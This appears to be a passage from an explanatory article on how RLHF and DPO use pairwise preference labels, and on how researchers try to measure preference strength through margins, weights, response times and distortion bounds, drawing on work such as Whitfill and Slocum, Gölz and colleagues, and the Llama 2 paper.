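# Measuring how strongly people prefer one AI output to another: costly feedback and pairwise labels

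## What does a pairwise label record, and what does it leave out?

A pairwise label records which of two outputs from an AI system a person preferred. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels because they want answers that are helpful, clear and safe, and nobody knows how to write those qualities down as a formula. The label leaves out preference strength, which is the difference in value between the two outputs to one person. Rejecting an answer for a misplaced comma produces the same label as rejecting an answer that would have poisoned somebody. Researchers in machine learning and economics have proposed several ways to measure preference strength. Some require the person giving feedback to spend money, time or effort, while others do not, such as asking how much better the preferred answer is.

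Training on human judgements of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a reward function that an engineer wrote in advance scores the results. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as learning in which people's feedback supplies the objective instead. They trace its modern form to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviors. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, says the method relies on a practical advantage of comparisons, that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

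### From two outputs to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and tune it on examples of good answers. They then give it a prompt, have it write two answers, and ask a labeler to pick one. Some interfaces also record the strength of the preference. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes that the developers reduced the eight points to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, and reports in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course that almost everyone in the field still does so. The chosen answer may not be good. If both answers are wrong, the label shows only which one the labeler found less bad.

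The developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The model then says:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

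The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If two answers have equal rewards, people pick each half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time, with a gap of 2 about 88%, and with a gap of 5 more than 99%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. It also assumes that people choose in a particular way, and they may not. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when this assumption fails, training with enough data settles on the rewards whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the real ones. Training therefore produces rewards even if people's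 choices didn't come from any such rewards.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score as the language model drifts from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the language model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

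The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known mathematical fact. For any reward function and any size of penalty, β, there is a formula for the best possible language model: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models:

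r(x, y) = β · log(probability of y under the new model / probability of y under the starting model) + a constant for prompt x

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The remaining terms can go into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the language model serves as its own reward model. DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and it makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It does not account for how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen answer.

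DPO is still used. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained with it after tuning on example answers and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model wrote the "chosen" answer and a much smaller one wrote the "rejected" answer. These labels assume that the larger model generally writes better answers, and they don't record whether any person preferred the chosen answer, or how strongly.

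### Order and distance

Pairwise labels leave out the strength of preferences, which economists and philosophers have long distinguished from their order. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers means anything, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences between them do too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can't tell from this order alone whether they think Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

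A lottery can measure the relative strength of a person's preferences. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until they like both options equally. If they do at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. That puts Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or at 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, and the rule u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first to the second.

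Changes of the form u′ = a·u + b, with a positive, never alter a choice between gambles, because the average values change by the same rule and stay in the same order. For example, an even gamble between options worth 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between options worth 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first is better. Under u′ = 4u + 1, the averages become 13 and 11, and the first is still better. But if only the 5 is raised to 10, the second gamble averages 5 and becomes the better one, even though the four options are still in the same order. A purely ordinal scale allows any change that preserves this order, so it can't be used to choose between gambles.

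A language model works like a set of such gambles, since it gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this similarity to apply standard results of decision theory to the choice between models. If a developer's preferences among models satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, the developer ranks models by adding up, over all prompts and answers, the probability of each answer times its reward. The rewards are fixed except for one common unit and one constant per prompt. The constants don't affect the ranking, because every model must answer every prompt and so receives the same constants. The unit must be the same for all prompts, because multiplying the rewards by ten on cooking questions alone could change which model is best, even though the better answer to each question would stay the same.

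People do not fully satisfy those axioms. Lambert argues that essentially none of them hold for labelers, whose preferences shift while they work, depend on how a question is framed, and can be cyclic on complicated material, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any single number for preference strength is therefore an idealization. This is a reason to be cautious about measurements of strength, but it does not make plain labels adequate, because training that ignores strength still ends up favoring some prompts over others.

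### Three prompts

Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which two models answer the same three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. On the other two prompts, model B has slightly better spelling and style. Suppose the same person values all the differences in the same units.

| Prompt | Better answer | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
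| First writing task | B | 0.2 |
| Second writing task | B | 0.2 |

B wins two of the three labels, but A is ahead by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6 when the values are added up. Changing the unit or adding a constant for each prompt leaves A ahead, but a nonlinear change to the scale may not. If avoiding the medical error were worth only 0.3, B would be the better model, but the three labels would be the same. With the original gains of 100 and 0.2, A is the better choice even if medical questions are rare, as long as they make up more than about one prompt in 500.

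If the developer could train a third model that gives the better answer on all three prompts, the labels would only need to record which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this is often impossible, because a model has limited capacity and the penalty holds it near its starting point. As evidence, they followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits the labels, fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. This does not show that the increases were unavoidable, since a longer run or more data might have reversed some of them. A higher loss on one pair also does not always mean a worse answer. But a developer who must accept worse answers on some prompts would want to know which of them matter. Whitfill and Slocum also turned the three-prompt example into a general proof that labels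 recording only direction cannot always identify the best model, and they propose asking labelers what they would pay for the better answer.

### Risk and disagreement

Preference strength matters not only for trade-offs between prompts but also for risky choices, which can arise within a single prompt. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe a system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose a vague answer is worth 0, a specific, useful answer is worth 1, and an attempt at a specific answer produces a harmful one once in 100 times. If the harmful answer is worth −10, the attempt averages 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 and is worth making. If the harmful answer is worth −1,000, the attempt averages about −9, and the system should stay vague. Every labeler would rank useful above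 vague and vague above harmful in both cases, so the order alone can't determine which action is better. The order is enough when a system can secure the top outcome for certain, though Kaufmann and colleagues argue that knowing strength would still help a reward model generalize from fewer comparisons.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models put a similar gap between the rewards for two responses whether annotators agreed on the better one or were split. This was true even when the training data included every annotator's label separately, not just the majority's. A language model trained on those rewards is rewarded about as much for taking a decisive side on a contested question as for giving an answer nearly everyone prefers.

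Measuring preference strength does not by itself resolve such splits, because each person's strengths are on a separate scale. If three labelers prefer a blunt answer by 1 unit each and two prefer a gentle one by 4 units each, adding the units makes the gentle answer win by 8 to 3. But a person's lottery choices determine their utilities only up to an arbitrary unit and constant, so we could multiply the first three people's numbers by ten without contradicting their choices, and the blunt answer would win by 30 to 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that cardinal utility lets us compare gains for the same person, but comparing gains between people requires the further assumption of a common unit. Two people may rank the three holidays identically and accept the same gambles even though the holidays range from torment to a dream come true for one and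 from bad to slightly less bad for the other. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this difficulty by treating the preference they want to satisfy as the developer's alone, but a company that wants its model to serve millions of users cannot avoid it so easily.

### Size, confidence and say

When someone proposes that a piece of feedback should "count for more", they may mean that the difference in reward is larger, that the label is more trustworthy, or that the person who gave it should have more influence than other people. We call these "size", "confidence" and "say".

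Size and confidence are the easiest to confuse because the Bradley-Terry model merges them. When people nearly always choose the same way, it infers a large gap in reward. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and almost everyone will prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the model estimates that the two improvements are equally large.

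People can be more certain about a less important choice. Suppose a proofreader compares two answers that differ by one possible typing error, worth 0.2, and is 99% sure which version is correct. A pharmacist compares two answers that recommend different doses of a drug. The wrong dose would be worse by 100 on the same scale, but the pharmacist is only 70% sure which one it is. The expected gain from following the proofreader is just under 0.2, and from following the pharmacist it is 70 − 30 = 40. If many proofreaders split 99 to 1 on the first pair and many pharmacists split 70 to 30 on the second, the Bradley-Terry model would assign the typing error a reward gap of about 4.6, more than five times the gap of about 0.85 it would assign the dose.

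How much say each labeler should get is also a separate question. Suppose the pharmacist works for the developer's largest customer, and the developer counts every label from that customer ten times. The extra weight doesn't make the dose more important or the pharmacist more likely to be right. It reflects a decision about whose preferences the model should follow, and measuring how strongly each person prefers an output can't justify that decision without a view about how to compare people.

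Asking labelers for a grade does not necessarily separate these meanings. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset in which annotators marked how strongly they preferred an answer on a scale of one to three. It tested whether stronger marks from some annotators predicted that another annotator, whose mark had been held out, would prefer the same answer. The results supported using such marks, but could not show whether a strong mark meant a bigger difference in quality or one that was easier to see. A payment is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who spends five dollars to register a preference may care a great deal about the difference or be very sure of being right, and may also have more money to spend.

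## Can preference strength be recovered from pairwise labels alone?

Pairwise labels can reveal preference strength only under assumptions about either how people make mistakes or what different answers have in common. Without such assumptions, even unlimited labels cannot determine which model a person would most prefer. Whitfill and Slocum proved this in 2025 using only two prompts.

### Same labels, different models

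Suppose a nurse and a novelist each want a model for their own use, and a developer has two candidates. Model A gives the safer answer to a question about drug doses, model B writes the better short story, and the two are identical on every other prompt. The nurse and the novelist agree on all of these comparisons. But the nurse values the safer answer at 100 and the better story at 1, and the novelist's values are the reverse. The nurse should get model A and the novelist model B.

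The developer asks the novelist and the nurse to each label as many pairs of answers as they can. They agree on the better answer to every prompt, so they give identical labels, and a training method that uses only labels returns the same model for both. If it returns A, the novelist gets the wrong model, and if it returns B, the nurse does. No method that uses only labels can therefore guarantee the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof doesn't depend on how the method works, so it covers RLHF, DPO and the variants that estimate strength with a reward model trained on plain labels. Choosing between A and B at random wouldn't help much, since each person would get the wrong model half the time.

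The nurse and the novelist make the proof easier to follow, but it doesn't require two people. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer who might hold either set of preferences. Even with no disagreement between people, the labels can't show which set the developer holds.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method without one may still pick the right model most of the time. The theorem also applies only to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which don't show how much a better answer to one prompt matters relative to a better answer to another. The nurse and the novelist could agree about every gamble between answers to the dose question, and about every gamble between stories, and still want different models. Lotteries like the one over holiday destinations would therefore not settle the matter if each lottery stayed within one prompt. Asking the nurse and the novelist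 whether they would rather have the safer dose or the better story would settle it, because they would answer differently and the developer would need only their two choices. But real models differ on a huge number of prompts at once, and Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two models.

### Estimating strength from inconsistent choices

The proof also assumes that a label always shows which answer the person really prefers. Real labelers waver, and their inconsistency can carry information about strength. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a developer can run its formula backwards and calculate the gap in reward from the share of choices, p, that the better answer wins:

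gap = log(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 55% implies a gap of 0.2, 73% a gap of about 1 and 99.9% a gap of about 6.9. Suppose the nurse picks the safer dose in 99.9% of repeated trials and the better story in 73%, and the novelist does the same with the rates reversed. Their labels then differ, and the developer can tell which of them should get model A. The theorem doesn't apply because the labels are no longer determined by preference order alone.

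This method works only if people sometimes pick the worse answer. If someone always picks the better one, their choices reveal which answer they prefer but not how strongly. The method also needs many choices between the same two answers to measure how often each is picked, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain just one label per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that if a developer fitted the Bradley-Terry model to one such pair alone, the estimated gap would grow without limit, because a larger gap always makes the observed choice more probable.

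Repeating the question would help measure small gaps much more than large ones. At a gap of 5, people pick the worse answer about 7 times in 1,000, and at a gap of 7 about once in 1,000. If 100 people labeled each pair, the chance that they would all agree would be about 51% at a gap of 5 and 91% at a gap of 7, so the two gaps would often look the same. At a gap of 20, the worse answer would win about once in 500 million choices, and no dataset could measure a gap of 100, the value given to the dangerous medical error in the three-prompt example, by counting mistakes.

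The calculation also depends on which curve is assumed to connect gaps to choices. The logistic curve is one common assumption, and the normal distribution, or bell curve, is another. They give similar results for close calls but differ most for the strongest preferences. Under the logistic curve, the gap behind a 99.9% win rate is about seven times the gap behind a 73% win rate, while under the bell curve it is about five times. Whitfill and Slocum found that the prices labelers put on better answers had thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is only indirect evidence about the curve, since prices vary from pair to pair for reasons other than wavering.

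Even with the right curve relating preference strength to choice probability, strength is hard to separate from care. In a standard psychological model of choice, a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, which is higher for someone taking more care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices depend only on the product of the threshold and the strength of the preference. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 and takes twice as much care will choose like someone who prefers it by 2. If all labelers took the same care over everything, this would only change the unit of measurement. But if a nurse studies medical answers and skims stories, the estimated strength of her medical preferences relative to her story preferences will be wrong. And when a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error both win nearly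 every time, no curve can be used to recover which preference is stronger.

### Learning from related pairs

Kaufmann and colleagues argue, however, that a reward model can pick up some information about strength by generalizing across pairs, even if nobody labels any pair twice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a simple way this can work. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Suppose the answers in 1,000 different pairs differ by a dosing error, and those in 1,000 other pairs differ by a clumsy sentence. If labelers reject the dosing errors 99% of the time and the clumsy sentences 60% of the time, training can give the two flaws weights of about 4.6 and 0.4.

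Some pairs reveal the relative weights of faults even if labelers never make mistakes. If labelers consistently prefer an answer with ten clumsy sentences to an answer with one dosing error, the error must weigh more than ten clumsy sentences, provided that the weights of faults add up. Enough pairs like this would narrow down how many clumsy sentences weigh as much as one dosing error. This method avoids the impossibility theorem by assuming that a fault has the same weight wherever it occurs. That assumption fails if a clumsy sentence ruins a story but hardly matters in an answer about drug doses.

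Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models learn strength in this way. They simulated people whose values they knew, trained Bradley-Terry models on the simulated choices, and compared the predicted sizes of the differences between items with the true sizes. The two were reliably correlated, even when the simulated people never chose the worse item. This shows that a model can learn something about strength from plain labels, but not that the strengths are right for real people, because the simulated choices followed from the values by design. They also argue that RLHF would be unlikely to work as well as it does if the reward differences were arbitrary. But RLHF could do well just by making improvements that don't require trade-offs, for which the order of preference is enough.

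They accept that preference strength learned this way can be weak and noisy, and they supplement it with other signals, such as response times. They also describe a limit that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove. If labelers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their labels give no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Almost all preference data for chatbots has this structure, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The value of a better poem is linked to the value of better code only through whatever features the reward model happens to use for both.

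### When people disagree

Companies pool labels from many people, which loses further information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large this loss can be. They assume that each person assigns every possible answer a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, where the reward gap is β times the difference in u.

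β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If someone would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The aim is to train a model whose answers have the highest average value across people. Such an average requires a common unit, which Gölz and colleagues supply by putting everyone on the same scale with the same β.

"Distortion" measures this loss. It is the highest average value that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value the trained model achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half of the possible value.

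Some distortion is unavoidable, as an example with 1,000 people shows. Suppose 187 of them value one particular answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 813 value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, about 185 of the 187 choose the special answer when they see it in a pair, and so do about 315 of the 813, so it gets about half the votes. The other answers also tie with each other, because each person values them equally. The special answer has an average value of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, but every pair in the data splits about evenly. If each person gives one label, a training method can find the special answer only by luck.

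The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as preferences get stronger. The 187 people care ten times as much as the others do, but this moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. At β = 4.6 this is about 2.34, and for large β it is close to β/2. It grows with β because more reliable choices reveal less about strength. In the limit, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note, people always choose what they value more and their choices reveal nothing about intensity.

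More labels from the same person can help. If someone compared the same answers many times, with their choices varying independently each time, a developer could estimate that person's values and lose nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that rankings of three or more answers can identify differing preferences in a population where separate pairwise choices can't. But a training method must be designed to use this information. The bound stays the same, even when each person makes several comparisons, for methods such as RLHF that seldom select an answer that loses to every other answer head to head.

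### How much do the usual methods lose?

Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF and DPO with Nash learning, a less common method. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons, and it doesn't give each answer a score. The table shows their results for unlimited data. The "limit on drift" is how far training may move the model from its starting point, and it has the same effect as the usual penalty.

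| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 at β = 4.6; about β/2 for large β | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | Between 2.34 and 5.5 at β = 4.6; at least about β for large β | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. At β = 4.6, it delivers at least 43% of the best possible average value. This holds for any population, starting model, limit on drift and way of choosing which pairs people see. The upper limit of 5.5 for RLHF and DPO requires the two answers in each pair to come independently from the same source. Even then, a limit on drift can cause the exponential losses. If the choice of one answer can depend on the other, their distortion has no upper bound. DPO shares RLHF's results because the two methods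 are equivalent in this setup.

The exponential losses occur when people mostly compare answers that the trained model will seldom give. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, illustrated here with β = 10 and 1,000 people. All but one of them value a polished answer at 1, a plain answer at 0.1 and an eccentric answer at 0. The last person values the eccentric answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly every comparison involves the polished answer, but the starting model almost never writes it. In 10,000 comparisons with the polished answer, the plain answer wins about 6 times and the eccentric answer about 10 times, nearly always because the last person chooses it. RLHF therefore gives the eccentric answer a higher reward than the plain one. The limit on drift keeps the polished answer rare, so the model learns to give the eccentric answer almost every time, even though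 the plain answer's average value is 100 times as high.

This is a worst case, and it depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do if the starting model writes the answers that people compare, though even then they expect no better than the figures without a limit on drift. The debate has continued in a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites. The analysis by Gölz and colleagues may also understate the problem, because it considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the model can give the best permitted mix of answers to each. The trade-offs between prompts, which concern Whitfill and Slocum, would add to the problem.

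The same results apply to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, ranks models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be worth much less to the average user than one ranked below it.

A developer can reduce the loss by giving different groups of users different answers. Chatbots with user accounts have some information about who is asking, and Brodkey and colleagues designed a version of Nash learning that uses it. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using held-out ratings to measure the value each group received. With ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which means it got about 78% of the value it could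 have had. With their method, the distortion was 1.08, or about 93% of the possible value. The method works best when the members of a group share a favorite answer, because the developer then needs to know only the order of their preferences, not the strength. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case does not improve.

### Counting the majority

Another proposal, *The Sign Estimator* (2025; ICML 2026), keeps a single reward model for everyone but changes how training combines the labels. It starts from a flaw in the standard approach. Suppose half of all users prefer answer A to answer B by 6 units and the other half prefer B by 4, so that A is better by 1 on average. The logistic curve turns these preferences into choice rates for A of 99.8% and 1.8%, which average 50.8%. From that average, the Bradley-Terry model infers a gap of just 0.03. If everyone prefers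 answer C to answer D by half a unit, C wins 62% of the time and the model correctly infers a gap of 0.5. Training would therefore treat C's advantage over D as 16 times larger than A's advantage over B, although on average it is only half as large. When a reward model can't fit every pair, it will tend to fit worse on the pairs where people disagree strongly.

The Sign Estimator trains the reward model to rank as many labeled pairs as possible in the right order. Unlike standard training, it does not also train the model to predict how often each answer wins. Farias (2026) developed the method with Ali Aouad and Aymane El Gadarri, and in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity* he describes it as a new use of Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, an older statistical method. The number of misranked pairs is hard to minimize directly because a small change to the model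 usually leaves it the same. The researchers therefore replace the count with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training until it is nearly a step.

The method assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person who likes A more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. In the example, 6 and −4 both lie 5 units from the average of 1. Under this assumption, the answer with the higher average value always wins more than half of the labels, though possibly by a small margin. A reward model that ranks answers by their average value will then disagree with the fewest labels, so training with enough data will produce it.

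In general, this method recovers only the order of the average values. If value is a weighted sum of known features and the pairs are varied enough, it also recovers the average weights, up to one common factor, which is enough to compare the sizes of differences. This works because trade-offs between features carry information about their relative importance, as when labelers accept ten clumsy sentences to avoid a dosing error. But the method needs a lot of data. The paper's error bound shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels.

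*The Sign Estimator* tested its method on 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real ones. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers derived each person's feature weights from these estimates. Standard training ranked about 12% of the pairs differently from the true average preference, and the Sign Estimator about 8%. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees with standard training and 41 with the Sign Estimator. An angle of 0 would mean that every relative weight was right, and 90 that the two sets of weights were unrelated. So the Sign Estimator got the order mostly right, but its estimates of relative strength were still fairly inaccurate. It also did better than a method that sorted labelers into groups by their answers. According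 to the paper's conference summary, the Sign Estimator predicted preferences more accurately on real human feedback too.

The simulated population did not fully satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. How far real preferences depart from symmetry is uncertain. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examined 68,448 valuations in an economics dataset and found that they were asymmetric, with a median $2.77 above the mean. These were not valuations of chatbot answers, but the finding is a reason not to assume symmetry.

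Strength also matters most when the population is lopsided. Suppose 80 people in 100 prefer an answer by 1 unit, and the other 20 would be harmed by it and prefer the alternative by 10. The alternative is better by 1.2 units on average, but the first answer wins about 58% of the labels, so both standard training and the Sign Estimator would favor it. The win rate would be the same if all 100 people preferred the first answer by about a third of a unit. With one label per person, a developer can't tell these two populations apart.

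## Do ratings, response times and agreement supply the missing strength?

Developers can collect some signals of preference strength without asking annotators to give anything up. They can ask annotators to grade a preference as "slightly better" or "much better", time each choice, or have several people label the same pair and count how many agree.

Graded labels would help with the lopsided population, where 80 people prefer one answer by 1 unit and 20 prefer the other by 10. Plain labels favor the first answer. Suppose the 80 mark their choices "slightly better", the 20 mark theirs "much better", and the developer counts each "much better" as three labels. The second answer then wins by about 82 to 58. But the developer chose the factor of three. Even if everyone uses the words in the same way, the grades show only that the 20 have stronger preferences, and they would be the same if those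 preferences were twice or ten times as strong.

A grade is therefore ordinal information about strength, but enough ordinal information can produce a cardinal scale. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ordering of differences in value determines the values themselves, apart from the unit and the zero point. For example, if someone judges the step from a useless answer to an adequate one to be as large as the step from the adequate answer to an excellent one, and the useless answer is worth 0 and the excellent one 1, then the adequate answer must be worth 0.5. Three or four grades give only a rough version of this ordering, because all pairs with the same grade look equally important, and both a corrected drug dose and a livelier poem may be graded "much better".

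### Margins, weights and targets

A training method can use a grade in three ways. Ordinary training minimizes the loss −log σ(d), where d is the gap in reward that the model predicts between the chosen and the rejected answer, and σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. This loss shrinks as the gap grows. Suppose an annotator marks a pair "much better", the developer codes this grade as 3, and the model currently predicts a gap of 1.

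A margin subtracts the grade, here 3, from the gap before computing the loss. A weight multiplies the ordinary loss by 3. A regression target treats 3 as the correct gap and penalizes the squared difference between the actual gap and 3. The table shows the loss for this pair and the "pull", which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. When the pull is negative, training narrows the gap.

| Use of the grade | Loss | Loss at d = 1 | Pull at d = 1 | Pull at d = 3 | Pull at d = 6 |
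|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − 3) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight | −3 · log σ(d) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Regression target | (d − 3)² | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | −6.00 |

Training with the margin keeps widening the gap noticeably until it is well above 3, while training with the target moves the gap to 3 from either side. The weight has the same effect as adding two more copies of the label. If nine out of ten annotators prefer an answer and everyone marks "much better", the weighted loss gives a gap of 2.2, the same as if everyone had marked "slightly better". The margin raises the gap to about 5.1. Weights change the result only when people who disagree use different grades, or when the model can't fit every pair.

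Margins and targets therefore treat a grade as the size of a difference, while weights treat it more like extra confidence in the label. Developers who use regression often train the model to predict a separate rating for each answer. They can also derive a margin from such ratings. In Lambert's example, a chosen answer rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 get a margin of 3. The target could also be a price, as in Whitfill and Slocum's proposal.

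### Meta's margins

Meta introduced the margin loss for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons. The researchers tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). They measured how often the helpfulness reward model scored the annotators' chosen answer higher.

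| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins improved overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. Accuracy is a poor test of whether a reward model has learned the strength of preferences, because it counts only whether the model ranks the two answers in the right order. A model could learn the sizes of differences much better without becoming more accurate. Touvron and colleagues also found that the margins pushed scores towards two extremes, more so when the margins were larger, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. A model that scores most answers very high or very low may predict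 choices well and still misjudge how far apart the answers are.

Even without a margin, the reward model was far more accurate on pairs with strong grades. Annotators also agreed more on those pairs. Both results fit the idea that strong grades mark large differences, but we would also see them if strong grades marked differences that were easy to notice, whatever their size.

Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the decision to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures for the effect. A reward model with enough data may learn relative sizes from related pairs, so that grades add less. Or Meta may have measured improvement by accuracy, which would have missed most of the benefit.

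Annotators for Llama 3 graded their preferences on four levels. Meta trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better", in effect giving each pair a weight of 1 or 0. This removed many unreliable labels, but also the pairs from which the reward model could have learned which differences are small.

### Nvidia's comparison

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested all three uses of strength on the same prompts and answers. Nvidia's annotators first rated each answer separately on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness. They then compared the two answers to each prompt and marked one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The researchers trained reward models, starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on 6,766 of these pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must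 score the better of two answers higher.

Ordinary training and the margin loss both scored 91.5, the weighted loss scored 92.7, and regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Although the margin loss left the overall score unchanged, it raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The highest overall score, 93.7, came from training the regression model further on the comparisons with the weighted loss. Further training with the margin loss left that model at 93.0.

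The language model itself barely improved. Wang and colleagues also added the grades to DPO, again as a margin or a weight. On Arena Hard, a test of chatbots on difficult prompts, ordinary DPO scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the weighted version 52.9. Each score was uncertain by about 2 to 3 points, so the results showed no difference between the three versions.

### Grades as shares of the population

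How much should "slightly better" count? Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose giving the phrase a numerical meaning. They would tell annotators to mark an answer "slightly better" if they think 75% of the population would prefer it. The label then becomes a number Z between 0 and 1, and the loss is

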